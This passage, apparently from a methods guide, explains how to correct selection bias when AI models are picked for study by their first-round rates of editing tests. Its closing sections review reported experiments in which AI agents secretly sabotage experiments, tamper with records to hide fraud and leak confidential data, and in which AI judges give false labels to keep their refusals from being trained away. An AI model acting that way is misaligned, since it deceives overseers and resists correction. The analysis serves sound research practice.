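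The team can also check whether a model's behaviour has changed, but repeating the first-round task is a poor way to do this. If A's rate falls from 85% to 65%, the provider may have changed the model, or A may have been lucky to reach 85%. The team needs a measurement that played no part in the selection. For example, it could give every model 100 short coding questions in the first round and repeat them before the second. If a model's accuracy fell from 80% to 60%, regression to the mean would not explain the fall, and chance alone would rarely cause it. An unchanged score would not prove that the model is the same, since an update could change only how often it edits tests.

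Gringras compared successive versions of GPT in small exploratory comparisons. The gap between patients and doctors was +0.82 points in GPT-4o, −0.52 in GPT-5.2 and −1.27 in GPT-5.4. The negative figures come from empty answers to doctors, and the tests of GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 were too small to establish a trend. These are also separately named models, so an unannounced update to one model would probably change less. Still, a result for one version may not hold for the next.

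### Testing on the next model released

Testing on a model released later can also protect a study, because researchers can't have adjusted their methods to suit a model that didn't exist yet. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah) proposes that researchers finalize their method using current models, register it with a rule for which future models are eligible, and run it on the first eligible model released.

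Choosing models by their first results resembles a problem in studies that use language models to label data. A researcher can keep changing the configuration (the prompt and its settings) until the labels support the desired conclusion, which is a form of p-hacking. The difference is that the researcher is selecting a configuration instead of a model.

The eligibility rule must let an outsider decide whether any new release qualifies. The researchers recommend naming model families and fixing limits such as a maximum price, a minimum benchmark score or a maximum share of invalid answers. The rule should also cover what happens if a provider launches a new family.

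The researchers tested the idea on two tasks with known answers. In one, models labelled 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by a person or by AI. The researchers took the true share of AI reviews to be 0%, because they were written before public chatbots became widely available. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day had fewer in about 50% of pairs. The researchers counted a configuration's result as false if it labelled at least 3% of reviews as AI, or chose the second day in at least 53% of pairs.

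The researchers tried 11 configurations on 20 models from four providers. Some configurations pushed the model towards a conclusion, for example by suggesting that polished wording is a sign of AI. Others changed only the settings or asked for ten labels at once. For each false result, they checked whether the same configuration would also have produced a false result on the next model released.

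| Task | False results | Blocked by the next model | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 (73.9%) | 53.5% to 87.5% |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 (72.7%) | 58.2% to 83.7% |

The researchers then followed their own protocol. Seven configurations had produced false results on GPT 5.4, the last model before they registered their plan, and six of the seven did not on Grok 4.20, the first eligible release afterwards. With only seven cases, the 95% interval for that share runs from about 49% to 97%. GPT 5.4 was not on the registered list of pilot models, but this makes little difference, because five configurations had produced false results on GPT 5.3, released two days earlier, and none of them did on Grok 4.20.

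A dishonest researcher could register the configuration with the most extreme result on the latest model, or the one that had worked most often so far. Testing on the next model still blocked at least 60% of false results under either strategy. For each provider taken separately, it blocked at least 50%, though some of these figures come from very few cases.

To check whether the protocol also hid real effects, the researchers resampled the food diaries so that the second day really was lower in 55% to 95% of pairs. They compared how often the next model confirmed an effect found on one model with how often the original model confirmed it when tested again on resampled diaries. The confidence intervals for the two rates overlapped at every effect size. This suggests no large loss of power, but overlapping intervals can't rule out a small one.

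The blocking rates look less impressive given how often configurations produce false results anyway. In the food task, 44 of the 184 valid combinations of model and configuration (24%) reached 53%. A configuration that had reached 53% on one model did so on the next only slightly more often, 27% of the time. Choosing days at random would reach 53% on 100 pairs about 31% of the time. Many of these false results were therefore probably luck, and testing the same model on new diaries might have exposed them. In the review task, the corresponding figures are 12% and 26%, so some configurations do seem prone to false results on more than one model. Thomas and colleagues did not measure how many false results would disappear if the researcher tested the same model on new data, so the study can't separate the benefit of a new model from that of any fresh test.

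Waiting for a newer model and then choosing the method would not give the same protection. Four of the six models released after the researchers registered their plan still had at least one configuration that produced a false result, and a researcher free to search through configurations would find it.

A researcher who registered on a random day and accepted models from all four providers would have waited 14.5 days on average, with a median of 10.3. The wait could be much longer for the invented study, because it needs a model that edits the tests often enough that an intervention could reduce the rate, and later models may rarely do so. In the review task, none of the five models released after Grok 4.20 reached the 3% threshold under any configuration.

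Testing the next release is also a poor replacement for fresh runs on the four chosen models, though it is a useful addition to the second round. If the reporting tool works in A, C, E and G but fails in the next release, the new model may simply respond differently. If it works there too, the team has evidence that the effect extends to at least one model outside its original pool, but it still needs the fresh runs to know how large the effect is in the four it chose. Since the invented rule admits later models only as an exploratory extension, the team would need to register a separate plan to make this test confirmatory.

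### When separate data are not enough

All these precautions rely on new data to remove the luck in the selection. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) argue in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* that splitting the data can fail to remove the winner's curse. Their argument concerns studies that use a statistical model to predict what would have happened under decisions nobody made, choose the decisions with the best predictions, and report the predicted benefit. Of 55 relevant papers they found in the journal *Management Science*, 53 evaluated their decisions this way.

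In a simplified version of their first example, a treatment's benefit rises steadily with the dose, reaches 100 at 99% of the maximum dose, and then drops to zero at the maximum. A researcher fits a straight line through zero to data from every dose. The line fits very well almost everywhere, with a typical error of about 6 points, but predicts a benefit of 99.5 at the maximum dose, where the true benefit is zero. The researcher picks that dose because the line is highest there. Splitting the data doesn't help, because with enough data each half gives the same line and the same error.

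If the prediction errors average zero for every possible decision, using separate data removes the bias. If the predictions are systematically too high for some decisions, the researcher will tend to choose those decisions, and a second model with the same flaw will confirm the choice. Bastani and colleagues show that this can happen even when the model could represent the true relationship, because methods that keep estimates stable in small samples also introduce systematic errors.

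Another simulation assigned refugees to 43 places in the United States, using data constructed so that no assignment could raise expected employment. Evaluations based on predictions still reported gains of around 60%, within the 22% to 75% found in published studies of refugee assignment.

This argument does not affect a simple comparison of rates, where fresh runs still remove the selection bias. In the invented study, the team runs every chosen model with the control and with each intervention, so it doesn't have to predict any outcome. Bastani and colleagues themselves note that ordinary averages are unbiased when researchers compare a few treatments applied to everyone, as in an A/B test.

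The argument would apply if the team left some combinations of model and intervention untested to save money. Suppose it ran only two interventions on each model, predicted the effects of the rest with a regression on model size and first-round rate, and reported the predicted effect of the best intervention for each model. If the regression were wrong about large models, for example, the team could choose the same useless intervention for all of them, and a second regression on separate runs could have the same error. The team could still use the regression to decide which combinations to run next, as long as it measured their effects in new runs.

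## Estimating effects when first-round data are reused

Sometimes a team can't make fresh control runs. Suppose the provider withdraws model C after the team has made 50 runs with the reporting tool but no new control runs. Its only runs without an intervention are the 20 from the first round, in which C edited the tests nine times. In other studies the team can make fresh runs, but they are so expensive that it doesn't want to discard the old ones. In both cases the first-round rate is probably too high, because the team chose the model for its high rate in that round.

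Several methods can correct such a rate under different assumptions, but none can correct for a change in the task, settings or model between rounds. The numbers below are again only illustrative.

### Shrinkage

Shrinkage moves each model's observed rate towards the average of the whole pool. If the true rates across models follow a Beta(a, b) distribution, their average is a/(a + b), and the expected true rate of a model with x cases in n runs is

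(x + a)/(n + a + b)

This estimate comes from Bayes' theorem. The beta density is proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹, and the probability of x cases in n runs is proportional to pˣ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ. Their product is proportional to the density of another beta distribution, Beta(x + a, n − x + b), and the estimate is its mean, (x + a)/(n + a + b). This is the same as adding a + b imaginary runs, of which a are cases. With Beta(1, 4), which has a mean of 20%, a model with 10 cases in 20 runs gets an estimate of 11/25, or 44%, instead of 50%. With 50 cases in 100 runs, it would get 49%.

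The formula doesn't include the selection rule. If the team chose models only by their counts, a model with 10 cases in 20 runs has the same expected rate whether or not the team kept it. But the estimates are right only on average across the pool. With a Beta(1, 4) prior, a model with a true rate of 85% would get an average estimate of 72%, 13 points too low.

The team also has to get a and b from somewhere, usually from the same fourteen models. In the invented study, the counts average 5 out of 20 and have a variance of 24.5. If every model had the same true rate, the variance would be about 3.75. Under a beta distribution with average m, the variance of the counts is

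n × m(1 − m) × [1 + (n − 1)/(a + b + 1)]

Solving for a + b gives about 2.4, so a is about 0.6 and b about 1.8. The estimate for model A, which had 17 cases in 20 runs, is then 78%. If the team leaves A out when estimating the distribution, a + b rises to about 5.0 and A's estimate falls to 72%. A single model can change the answer this much because fourteen models provide little information about how true rates are spread. Models from the same developer may also behave alike, so the pool may contain less information than fourteen independent models would.

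The usual interval from this calculation is too narrow because it treats a and b as known. The team can give a and b probability distributions and average over them, or at least repeat the calculation with several plausible values. The choice of a and b matters little for C, whose estimate is 43% with the fitted distribution and 40% with Beta(1, 4), while the standard error of a rate based on 20 runs is about 11 points.

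The team can shrink effects in the same way. Suppose the true effects across models follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance τ². An estimated effect d with standard error s then becomes

m + (d − m) × τ²/(τ² + s²)

In the earlier pilot of the reporting tool, the three best models had an average estimated effect of 30 points, with a standard error of 15.7 for each model. If true effects averaged 10 points with a standard deviation of 10, the formula would reduce 30 points to about 16. But every model in that example had the same true effect of 10 points, so τ was zero and the right answer was the average, 10 points. The team could instead report the average over all fourteen models, which involves no selection and has a standard error of about 4 points, but it can't show whether the tool works better in some models than in others.

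### Conditional likelihood

If the team selected models by a known rule, it can estimate a selected model's true rate by finding the rate that best explains its count, given that it passed. Suppose the team kept every model with at least 4 cases in 20 runs, and one of them had 5. The naive estimate of that model's rate is 25%.

Without any selection, the probability of 5 cases is 15,504 × p⁵(1 − p)¹⁵, where p is the true rate. But the team would not be estimating this model's rate if it had shown fewer than 4 cases. The team therefore divides by S(p), the probability of 4 or more cases:

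L(p) = 15,504 × p⁵(1 − p)¹⁵ / S(p)

The conditional estimate is the value of p that maximizes L(p), which we find by setting the derivative of log L(p) to zero. The derivative of the numerator's logarithm is (5 − 20p)/(p(1 − p)), and the derivative of log S(p) is (M(p) − 20p)/(p(1 − p)), where M(p) is the average count among models that pass. These are equal when M(p) = 5, so the estimate is the true rate that would make passing models average exactly 5 cases.

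| True rate | Chance of passing | Average count if the model passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13% | 4.4 |
| 15% | 35% | 4.8 |
| 18% | 50% | 5.0 |
| 20% | 59% | 5.2 |
| 25% | 77% | 5.7 |

The conditional estimate is therefore about 18%. The correction almost disappears for counts far above the threshold, so a model with 10 cases still gets an estimate of 50%.

However, the method is unstable close to the threshold. It estimates a rate of 27% for a model with 6 cases, 18% for one with 5, and 0% for one with exactly 4. The last estimate is 0% because even models with tiny true rates average slightly more than 4 cases when they pass. It shouldn't be reported, since a model that edited the tests four times can't have a true rate of zero. The estimates are also biased. If the true rate is 10%, they average about 7% among models that pass, though this is much closer than the naive average of 22%.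 For the model with 5 cases, the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 49%, compared with 9% to 49% if the team ignored the selection.

The threshold for each model depends on the whole selection rule. The invented rule takes the eligible model with the highest count from each developer, so C needed at least 5 cases and at least as many as F. Model A needed at least 11, the count for B. The table gives estimates for the four chosen models from both shrinkage with the fitted distribution and conditional likelihood.

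| Model | Observed rate | Shrinkage | Conditional likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 78% | 85% |
| C | 45% | 43% | 44% |
| E | 35% | 34% | 31% |
| G | 25% | 25% | 0% |

The methods disagree most about G, which passed with the minimum count. Shrinkage leaves it at 25% because that is the average of the pool. Conditional likelihood ignores the other models' rates and gives G a 95% interval of 0% to 47%. If the team has to use old control runs for G, it can't say much about how far an intervention lowered the rate.

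### Combining old and new runs without bias

If the team can do a few new runs, it can combine them with the old ones and still get an unbiased estimate. For example, suppose the model that met the "at least 4 of 20" cutoff with 5 cases edits the tests in 2 of 20 new control runs. The new runs alone give an estimate of 10%, which is unbiased but imprecise. Simply pooling all 40 runs gives 7/40, or 17.5%, which is biased upwards.

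The total of 7 cases contains all the information about the true rate, so the team can calculate how chance alone would divide those cases between the rounds. Since the model passed, the first round must have had at least 4. The possible divisions are 4 and 3 (59%), 5 and 2 (32%), 6 and 1 (8%), and 7 and 0 (1%). On average, the second round would have about 2.5 cases, so the combined estimate is 2.5/20, or about 12.5%.

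This estimate is unbiased because it averages the second-round rate, which is itself unbiased, over divisions that don't depend on the true rate. Averaging also reduces the noise. If the true rate is 10%, the standard error falls from 6.7 points with the new runs alone to 5.9 points with the combined estimate. Using 26 new runs alone would give about the same precision, so the 20 old runs add only about as much precision as six new ones. For a model that was almost certain to pass, they would add as much as nearly 20 new ones.

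Cohen and Sackrowitz (1989) derived an estimator of this kind for the option with the best first-round result, using normally distributed estimates. Bowden and Glimm (2008) extended it to rounds of different sizes and to options ranked second or lower. Let the winner's first-round estimate have variance σ₁² and its second-round estimate have variance σ₂². Let Z be their average, weighted by precision, and let c be the runner-up's first-round estimate. The unbiased estimate is

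Z − [σ₂²/√(σ₁² + σ₂²)] × φ(w)/Φ(w), where w = (Z − c)√(σ₁² + σ₂²)/σ₁²

φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is its cumulative probability. Suppose the pilot of the reporting tool had 20 runs per cell, and the best model showed an effect of 40 points and the runner-up 30. The team then makes 100 new runs per cell on the best model and measures an effect of 10 points. The pooled estimate Z is 15 points, and the formula reduces it to 10.5. If the runner-up had shown no effect, the best model would have been less likely to win by luck, and the formula would give 14.2.

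The formula assumes that the estimates are roughly normal and independent, that their variances are known, and that the team chose the model with the best first-round result. Estimates for different models are independent if each has its own control runs. Estimates for five interventions in one model are correlated because they share a control, so a team that chooses the best intervention needs a version of the formula that allows for the correlation.

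### Intervals for a selected winner

If the provider retires the best model after the pilot, there will be no second-round data to combine with the first. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2024), in *Inference on Winners*, developed intervals for this situation. *Valuing Winners* (2026) explains that their conditional method starts from the distribution of the winner's estimate given that it won. The method produces a median-unbiased estimate, one equally likely to be too high or too low, and an interval with correct coverage for the option selected.

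In the example, the winner's estimate had to exceed the runner-up's 30 points. The median-unbiased estimate is the true effect at which a winner's estimate would be above the observed 40 points half the time. With a standard error of 15.7, this is about 28 points. The ordinary 95% interval runs from 9 to 71 points and seems to show that the tool works, but the conditional interval runs from −53 to 69, which includes zero.

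When the two best models are close, the conditional interval can become extremely long. If the runner-up had shown 39 points, the lower limit would be about −860, even though the scale stops at −100. Close results aren't rare, since the gap between the best two averages only about 8 points in this pilot when all fourteen models have the same true effect.

A simultaneous interval avoids the problem by covering all fourteen true effects at once with 95% probability, so it is valid whichever model wins. It extends 2.91 standard errors on either side, instead of 1.96, and here runs from −5 to 85 points. Andrews and colleagues also propose a hybrid that keeps the conditional interval inside a wider simultaneous one. If that outer interval has 99.5% coverage, the hybrid can't extend below about −16 points in the example. However, *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) points out that the hybrid guarantees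 95% coverage only on average over all the models that might have won, and no longer among the repetitions in which this particular model wins.

Tests of the winner have a similar weakness. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) shows that one conditional test rejects when the smallest p-value is less than α, the significance level, times the next smallest. The two best models in the example have one-sided p-values of 0.0053 and 0.028, so at the 5% level the winner's p-value would have to be below 0.0014. A simple simultaneous correction for fourteen models would require only 0.0036. The conditional test can outperform the simultaneous one only when some p-values are conservative, as they would be if the tool made some of the models worse.

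Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, add randomness to the selection. They report shorter intervals than existing methods, with winners almost as good as those chosen by taking the top of the list. They suggest leaderboards of AI models as one use. A team would have to include the randomness in its selection rule before choosing, so it can't apply the method to a choice it has already made.

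### Splitting the first-round runs

A team that expects to lose access to models can hold back some first-round runs. It might use the odd-numbered runs to choose the models and the even-numbered runs to estimate the chosen models' rates. If nobody looks at the even-numbered runs before the choice, they are as good as fresh runs for estimating those rates.

Splitting the pilot of the reporting tool in this way leaves 10 runs per cell for choosing models and 10 for estimating their effects. The three chosen models would show an average effect of 10 points, the true value, instead of 30. But the standard error of that average would be about 13 points, and the choice would be less reliable because it also uses only half the data. If the runs cover several programs, the team should hold back whole programs, so that a quirk of one program doesn't affect both the choice and the estimate.

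Splitting the first-round runs in half does not remove the selection bias if all of them were used to choose the models, because any luck that helped a model get chosen carries over, on average, to both halves. If a model was chosen after showing 5 cases in 20 runs, a random half of those runs will contain 2.5 cases on average, so the estimate will still average 25%.

The team can repair this by rerunning the rule using only one half of the data and accepting the resulting list, which means dropping models that fail on that half and adding any that newly pass. This works if the pilot tried the tool on all fourteen models, but not if the team has already run the interventions on only the models chosen from the full data, because a model that newly passes will have no intervention runs.

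Keeping only the models that pass both the original selection rule and the rule for one half of the data brings the bias back. Suppose every model has a true rate of 10%, the original rule was "at least 4 of 20", and the rule for one half is "at least 2 of 10". Models that pass both rules will average about 19% in the other half.

### When the choice was informal

The methods differ greatly in how much the team must know about its own selection.

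| Method | Bias | Variance | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinkage | None on average if the distribution is right, but unusual models move too far | Low | Results for the whole pool and a distribution of true rates |
| Conditional likelihood | Small far above the threshold, larger near it | High near the threshold | A rule that the team followed exactly |
| Two-stage unbiased estimator | None | No higher than with new runs alone | A rule that the team followed exactly, and some new runs |
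| Conditional interval for a winner | Its central estimate is median-unbiased | Very high when the leaders are close | A rule that the team followed exactly |
| Splitting before selection | None | High, because only some of the runs count | Held-back runs that did not affect the choice |

Suppose a team member kept a model with 5 cases in 20 runs because the count "looked high enough". Conditional likelihood divides by the probability that the selection rule would keep a model, but no rule was stated here. The estimated rate is 23% if the unspoken threshold was 3, 18% if it was 4, and 0% if it was 5. Nobody can recover the true threshold by asking the team member afterwards, because people who are pleased with a choice readily remember a reason for it.

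The team can report that range of estimates as a sensitivity analysis, but no exact correction exists. Shrinkage usually works better here because it doesn't use the threshold. It still fails if the selection of models depended on information left out of the analysis, such as ten early runs with the reporting tool, and it's impossible if the team kept no record of the models it rejected.

### Testing several cells of the matrix

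The twenty comparisons in the invented study's second-round matrix need their own correction, separate from the one for selection. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each p-value must be below 0.05/20, or 0.0025. This keeps the chance of any false claim below 5%, however the results are correlated. With 50 runs per cell, though, the chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 20% in one model drops from about 60% to about 22%.

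That drawback is a good reason to plan fewer tests. The invented launch record has only five confirmatory comparisons, each an average over the four models, and it uses Holm's method, which gives the same protection as Bonferroni but rejects at least as often. The team sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4, and so on, stopping at the first failure. Suppose the five p-values are 0.004, 0.011, 0.015, 0.030 and 0.20. Only the first is significant under Bonferroni. The first three are significant under Holm, since 0.011 is below 0.0125 and 0.015 is below 0.0167, and the team then stops because 0.030 is above 0.025.

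Dunnett's method uses the fact that all five interventions share a control. With cells of equal size, it requires an effect of about 2.51 standard errors, only slightly below the 2.58 required by Bonferroni. The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of claims that are false, rather than the chance of making any false claim. It would accept four of the five results above. It suits an exploratory search through all twenty cells for effects worth testing again.

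Reusing data changes the number of tests to count. If the team chose four models entirely on their baseline rates and measured every effect in fresh runs, it needs to count only the twenty comparisons in its matrix. If it tried all five interventions on all fourteen models and then reported the best four models from the same data, it must count all seventy comparisons, which lowers the Bonferroni threshold to 0.0007. Even when a result passes this threshold, the estimated effect will usually be too large, because the correction limits false positives but doesn't adjust the estimates.

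### Clinical trials that change midway

Medical researchers face the same problem when they drop treatments partway through a trial or restrict enrolment to the patients who seem to benefit. These trials, which are said to have an adaptive design, often reuse the early patients' data because patients are scarce. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where drug regulators and companies agree on common standards, is preparing a guideline on adaptive designs called E20.

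On 25 June 2025, ICH endorsed a draft of E20 for public consultation. The American regulator's page for the draft, FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), is labelled "Not for implementation". The European regulator's page, EMA's *ICH E20 adaptive designs for clinical trials*, still invited suggestions in August 2026. ICH next met in November 2026. GMP Publishing's *ICH* news reports that a guideline on drug stability was adopted there "among other things", but doesn't mention E20. Anyone citing E20 should therefore check for a final version.

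ICH's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) covers only changes that researchers planned before the trial began. The plan must give the number and timing of the interim analyses, the kind of change allowed, the expected rule for making it, and the methods for the final analysis. If the researchers may drop a treatment or narrow the patient group, they must define in advance every effect they might estimate. For example, if the trial could continue with only one group of patients, they must name that group from the start.

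The draft doesn't always require researchers to follow the rule exactly. Suppose they planned to keep the more effective of two doses, but the higher dose has an unexpected safety problem. ICH generally recommends statistical methods that remain valid if researchers depart from the rule for such a reason. If the chosen method is valid only when the rule is followed strictly, as conditional likelihood would be, the protocol must say so.

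Tests that combine p-values from separate stages are a standard way to get this flexibility. In the pilot of the reporting tool, the best model had a one-sided p-value of 0.0053. Multiplying by fourteen, to allow for every model the team could have picked, gives 0.074, or a z-score of 1.45. The fresh runs showed an effect of 10 points with a standard error of 7.0, or a z-score of 1.43. If the team decided beforehand to weight the stages equally, the combined z-score is (1.45 + 1.43)/√2, or 2.03, with a one-sided p-value of 0.021. This is significant at the 2.5% level, although neither stage was significant alone. The test is valid even if the team chose the model informally, because the adjusted first-stage p-value allows for any choice. It supports only the claim that the tool has some effect in that model, so the team needs another method to estimate the size of the effect.

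ICH treats that estimate as a separate requirement. It warns that researchers who pick the treatment with the largest interim effect will, on average, overestimate that effect, even if they pick using a different outcome that predicts the main one. The same warning applies to a team that chooses models by how often they mention editing the tests and then measures how often they edit them. ICH asks researchers to assess both bias and variance, but generally expects "limited to no bias" in the main estimate. By that standard, an estimate from a two-stage unbiased estimator or from fresh data would be easier to defend as the main result than a shrinkage estimate, which accepts some bias for individual models to reduce variance.

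ICH also wants an independent committee to review the interim results, so that the people running the trial don't see them and change their behaviour. At the end, researchers should consider whether the results differ between stages. In the example, they would need to explain the drop from 40 points in the pilot to 10 points later, and selection would be the obvious explanation.

The draft ICH E20 guideline asks researchers to justify an adaptive design and compare it with simpler alternatives. *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that companies and industry groups objected because this seems to require more work than a conventional trial does. Their objection is somewhat reasonable in medicine, where a second trial can take years. A team that can rerun its models in a few days has much less reason to combine the stages.

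## Reporting the result and judging someone else's

Suppose the second round shows that the reporting tool lowers test editing by 20 percentage points on average in A, C, E and G. The estimate is unbiased because it comes from fresh runs. But writing that the tool "reduces test editing in AI models by 20 points" could still mislead readers, because the team never tried the tool on most of the fourteen models.

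### The scope of the claim

The 20-point reduction is the average for four models that had each edited the tests in at least a quarter of their first-round runs. If the tool had no effect on the other ten models, the average reduction over the whole pool would be 4 × 20/14, or 5.7 points. Six of those ten had edited the tests at least twice, and the ten together did so in 16% of their first-round runs. If the tool eliminated those edits, the average over the pool would be about 17 points. The results for the four chosen models don't show where the true average lies between these figures, and it could be below 5.7 points if the tool made some of the other models edit the tests more often.

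Which average matters depends on the reader. The 20-point average is the better guide for a company whose agent already edits tests. A company that uses all fourteen models and wants to install the tool everywhere needs the average over all of them.

The simplest way to avoid confusion is to say how the models were chosen in the same sentence as the effect. For example, the team could write, "In four models from different developers, chosen from fourteen because they often edited the tests, the tool reduced test editing by 20 points."

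### Rankings and correlations

Results from only the chosen models can't show how all fourteen rank. B had the second-highest count in the first round, but the rule left it out because A came from the same developer. A chart of the second-round control rates would show only A, C, E and G, so a reader might conclude that C was the second-worst model in the pool.

The team shouldn't rank developers by their chosen models either. Developer P's chosen model had the highest count of P's three models, while developer V had only one model in the pool. If every model had a true rate of 25%, the highest of three first-round rates would average 33%. Fresh runs would remove that difference, but if a developer's models truly differ, the worst of three will still tend to be worse than another developer's only model.

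Even testing every model doesn't guarantee a stable ranking. The post *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* covers six models and four safety benchmarks, and the order of the models reversed depending on the benchmark.

Choosing models by their behaviour also distorts correlations between that behaviour and other traits. Suppose that across a large pool, the rate of test editing has a correlation of 0.5 with coding skill, and both are normally distributed. If the team keeps the 30% of models with the highest rates, the correlation among them will be only about 0.28, because their rates vary much less than those of the whole pool. With just four models, a correlation must also exceed 0.95 to be significant at the 5% level. The team could easily conclude, wrongly, that skill is unrelated to test editing.

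Selection can also create a correlation that doesn't exist in the pool, which statisticians call Berkson's paradox. In a pool of sixteen models, four might be both skilled at coding and eager to please, four only skilled, four only eager and four neither, so the two traits are uncorrelated. If every model with at least one of the traits edits the tests, and the team chooses the models that do, it will choose twelve. Half of the eight skilled models it chose are eager to please, but all four of the unskilled ones are, so the team would find a correlation of −0.5 between skill and eagerness.

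A related mistake is to use a correlation between control rates and effects to claim that an intervention worked best in the models that misbehaved most. A control rate that is high by luck also raises the estimated effect, because both are calculated from the same control runs. If all the models had the same true rate and the intervention did nothing, the correlation would still be about 0.7 with the same number of runs for each model in each condition. The team can avoid this by comparing the effects with the first-round rates, which come from separate runs.

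### Scenarios refined against particular models

Researchers can be open about their selection and still publish figures that are easy to misread. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that misbehaved in simulated workplaces. It appeared on a blog of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The researchers wrote scenarios, ran them with an automated auditor that played the people around the agent, and revised them as they searched for clear failures. They then ran three scenarios 20 times on each of twelve or thirteen models. GPT-5.5 classified what the agent had done in every transcript.

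| Behaviour counted | Models used most in refining the scenario | Cases in 20 runs per model |
|---|---|---|
| Secretly sabotaging an AI lab's experiment | Opus 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro 11, Kimi K2.6 1, ten others 0 |
| Tampering with records to hide fraud | Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 | From DeepSeek V4 20 and Grok 4.3 19 down to Opus 4.5 2, Opus 4.8 1, and Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash 0 |
| Sending confidential information outside the company | Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Opus 4.7 3, six others 1 each, six others 0 |

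Secret sabotage occurred in 12 of 240 runs, or 5%. This average describes none of the models well, because 11 of the 12 cases came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose rate was 55% (95% interval: 34% to 74%). The interval accounts for random variation between runs, but not for any errors GPT-5.5 made in classifying them.

The zeros are harder to interpret. Lynch and colleagues warn that a low rate may mean only that they didn't find the version of the scenario in which that model would fail. Opus 4.5, for example, sent confidential information outside the company in earlier versions of the third scenario, but never in the 20 runs of the final one.

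High rates are less ambiguous than low ones. DeepSeek V4 tampered with records in every run, although the researchers had done much of their refining with other models. Opus 4.5, one of the models they had used for refining, did so in only two runs. Tailoring the scenario to a particular model doesn't explain that pattern. The result still covers only one scenario, though, and the researchers call their sabotage results "not a broad model ranking". They consider 20 runs enough to show that a behaviour recurs in a model, but too few to rank models by their rates.

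Readers also need to check that the rate measures the behaviour in the accompanying example. In the main example from the third scenario, Opus 4.5 helped a hesitant employee disclose confidential information. The count includes only agents that sent the information themselves, because the researchers had no reliable automated judge for coaching employees. Opus 4.5's count of zero therefore doesn't show that it rarely coaches them.

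### Comparing each model with itself

Lynch and colleagues also tested whether AI judges give false labels when they object to how the labels will be used. They chose 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds. Ten were about experiments designed to distress AI systems, and eight were about surveillance of citizens. Each judge had to say whether the agent had followed its instructions, and the correct answer was always no.

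In the standard condition, the prompt warned that the developer would use transcripts labelled non-compliant to discourage similar behaviour in future models. A truthful label would help train away the refusals. In the reversed condition, the prompt gave the same warning about transcripts labelled compliant. Each judge made 90 calls in each condition.

Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of calls in the standard condition and 16.7% in the reversed one. Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74.4% to 3.3%. In the standard condition, the five Claude judges had error rates between 62.2% and 85.6%, while GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 had rates between 1.1% and 14.4%.

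The gap between developers is weaker evidence than the change within each model, though it looks just as striking. The researchers chose subjects that Claude models often treat as morally important, and didn't search equally hard for subjects that might get a similar reaction from the other judges. Every refusal also came from a Claude model. The gap might shrink or reverse if the transcripts were chosen around refusals by GPT or Gemini.

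The change within Mythos Preview doesn't have this problem. The same judge read the same transcripts in both conditions, including any that Claude judges find hard to label, and only the stated consequence differed. The choice of transcripts therefore can't by itself explain why the error rate fell, although it probably affects how far the rate fell. The fall might be much smaller on subjects that matter less to Claude models.

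The 90 calls cover only 18 transcripts, but the 69-point fall is too large for this to matter much. Even if the transcripts differed from one another as much as possible, the standard error of the fall would be about 18 points.

The researchers reported later variations of the experiment for different sets of judges, and readers have to check the appendices to find out which.

| Variation | Judges with reported results |
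|---|---|
| Stricter definition of compliance | All, although the main chart shows only Claude judges |
| Option to decline to give a label | All |
| No mention of a training pipeline | Opus 4.8, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 |
| Auditor labels an agent after auditing it | Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with 10 runs per condition |

The appendix shows that the researchers also ran other developers' judges under the stricter definition, and most made almost no errors. Someone who saw only the main chart, which omits those judges, might suspect that the researchers had left out inconvenient results. The check without a training pipeline covers only four Claude judges, so it can't support a claim about other developers' judges or about Mythos Preview. Gemini 3.5 Flash is missing from the judging experiment because its developer released it later, a reason unrelated to how it would have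 performed.

The error rate also depends on which calls are counted in the denominator. Under the stricter definition, Mythos Preview's error rate in the standard condition fell from 85.6% to 6.7%, or six of 90 calls. However, it gave no usable label in 68 of those calls (75.6%), mostly because it refused to. Of the 22 labels it did give, six (27%) were wrong.

The researchers also raised the length limit for Opus 4.8 after seeing its results, because many of its calls had reached the limit before it gave a label. Running it again with the higher limit increased its error rate from 50.0% to 74.4%. They had a good reason for the change, and they report both figures, so readers can see that it made the finding stronger.

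### What to ask about someone else's result

A reader judging a result can start by counting the models the researchers tested, including any that appear only in an appendix. Li and Li (2026), in *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, altered models' internal activity to correct wrong decisions about when to use a tool. They tried this on seven models and stopped work on an eighth before any intervention. In five of the seven, their method worked better than random changes of the same size. But only three models went through the final test, whose rules the researchers had fixed beforehand, and only Qwen3-8B passed. Five of seven is the right figure for whether the method can change behaviour in the intended direction, and one of three for whether it met their full standard for a repair.

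The reader should then find out who chose the models or conditions, and what they had seen when they chose. A dated launch record helps, as long as it includes the choices that might look bad. Li and Li had three kinds of error that qualified for the final test, and kept only the one in which the model uses a tool when it should refuse. They left out another because its data contained no correct decisions for the method to spoil, so the method would have passed the check for harm automatically. They left out the third, in which the model uses a tool when it should ask for more information, because their method and a simpler one that adjusts the model's output scores had ranked in the opposite order on it during development.

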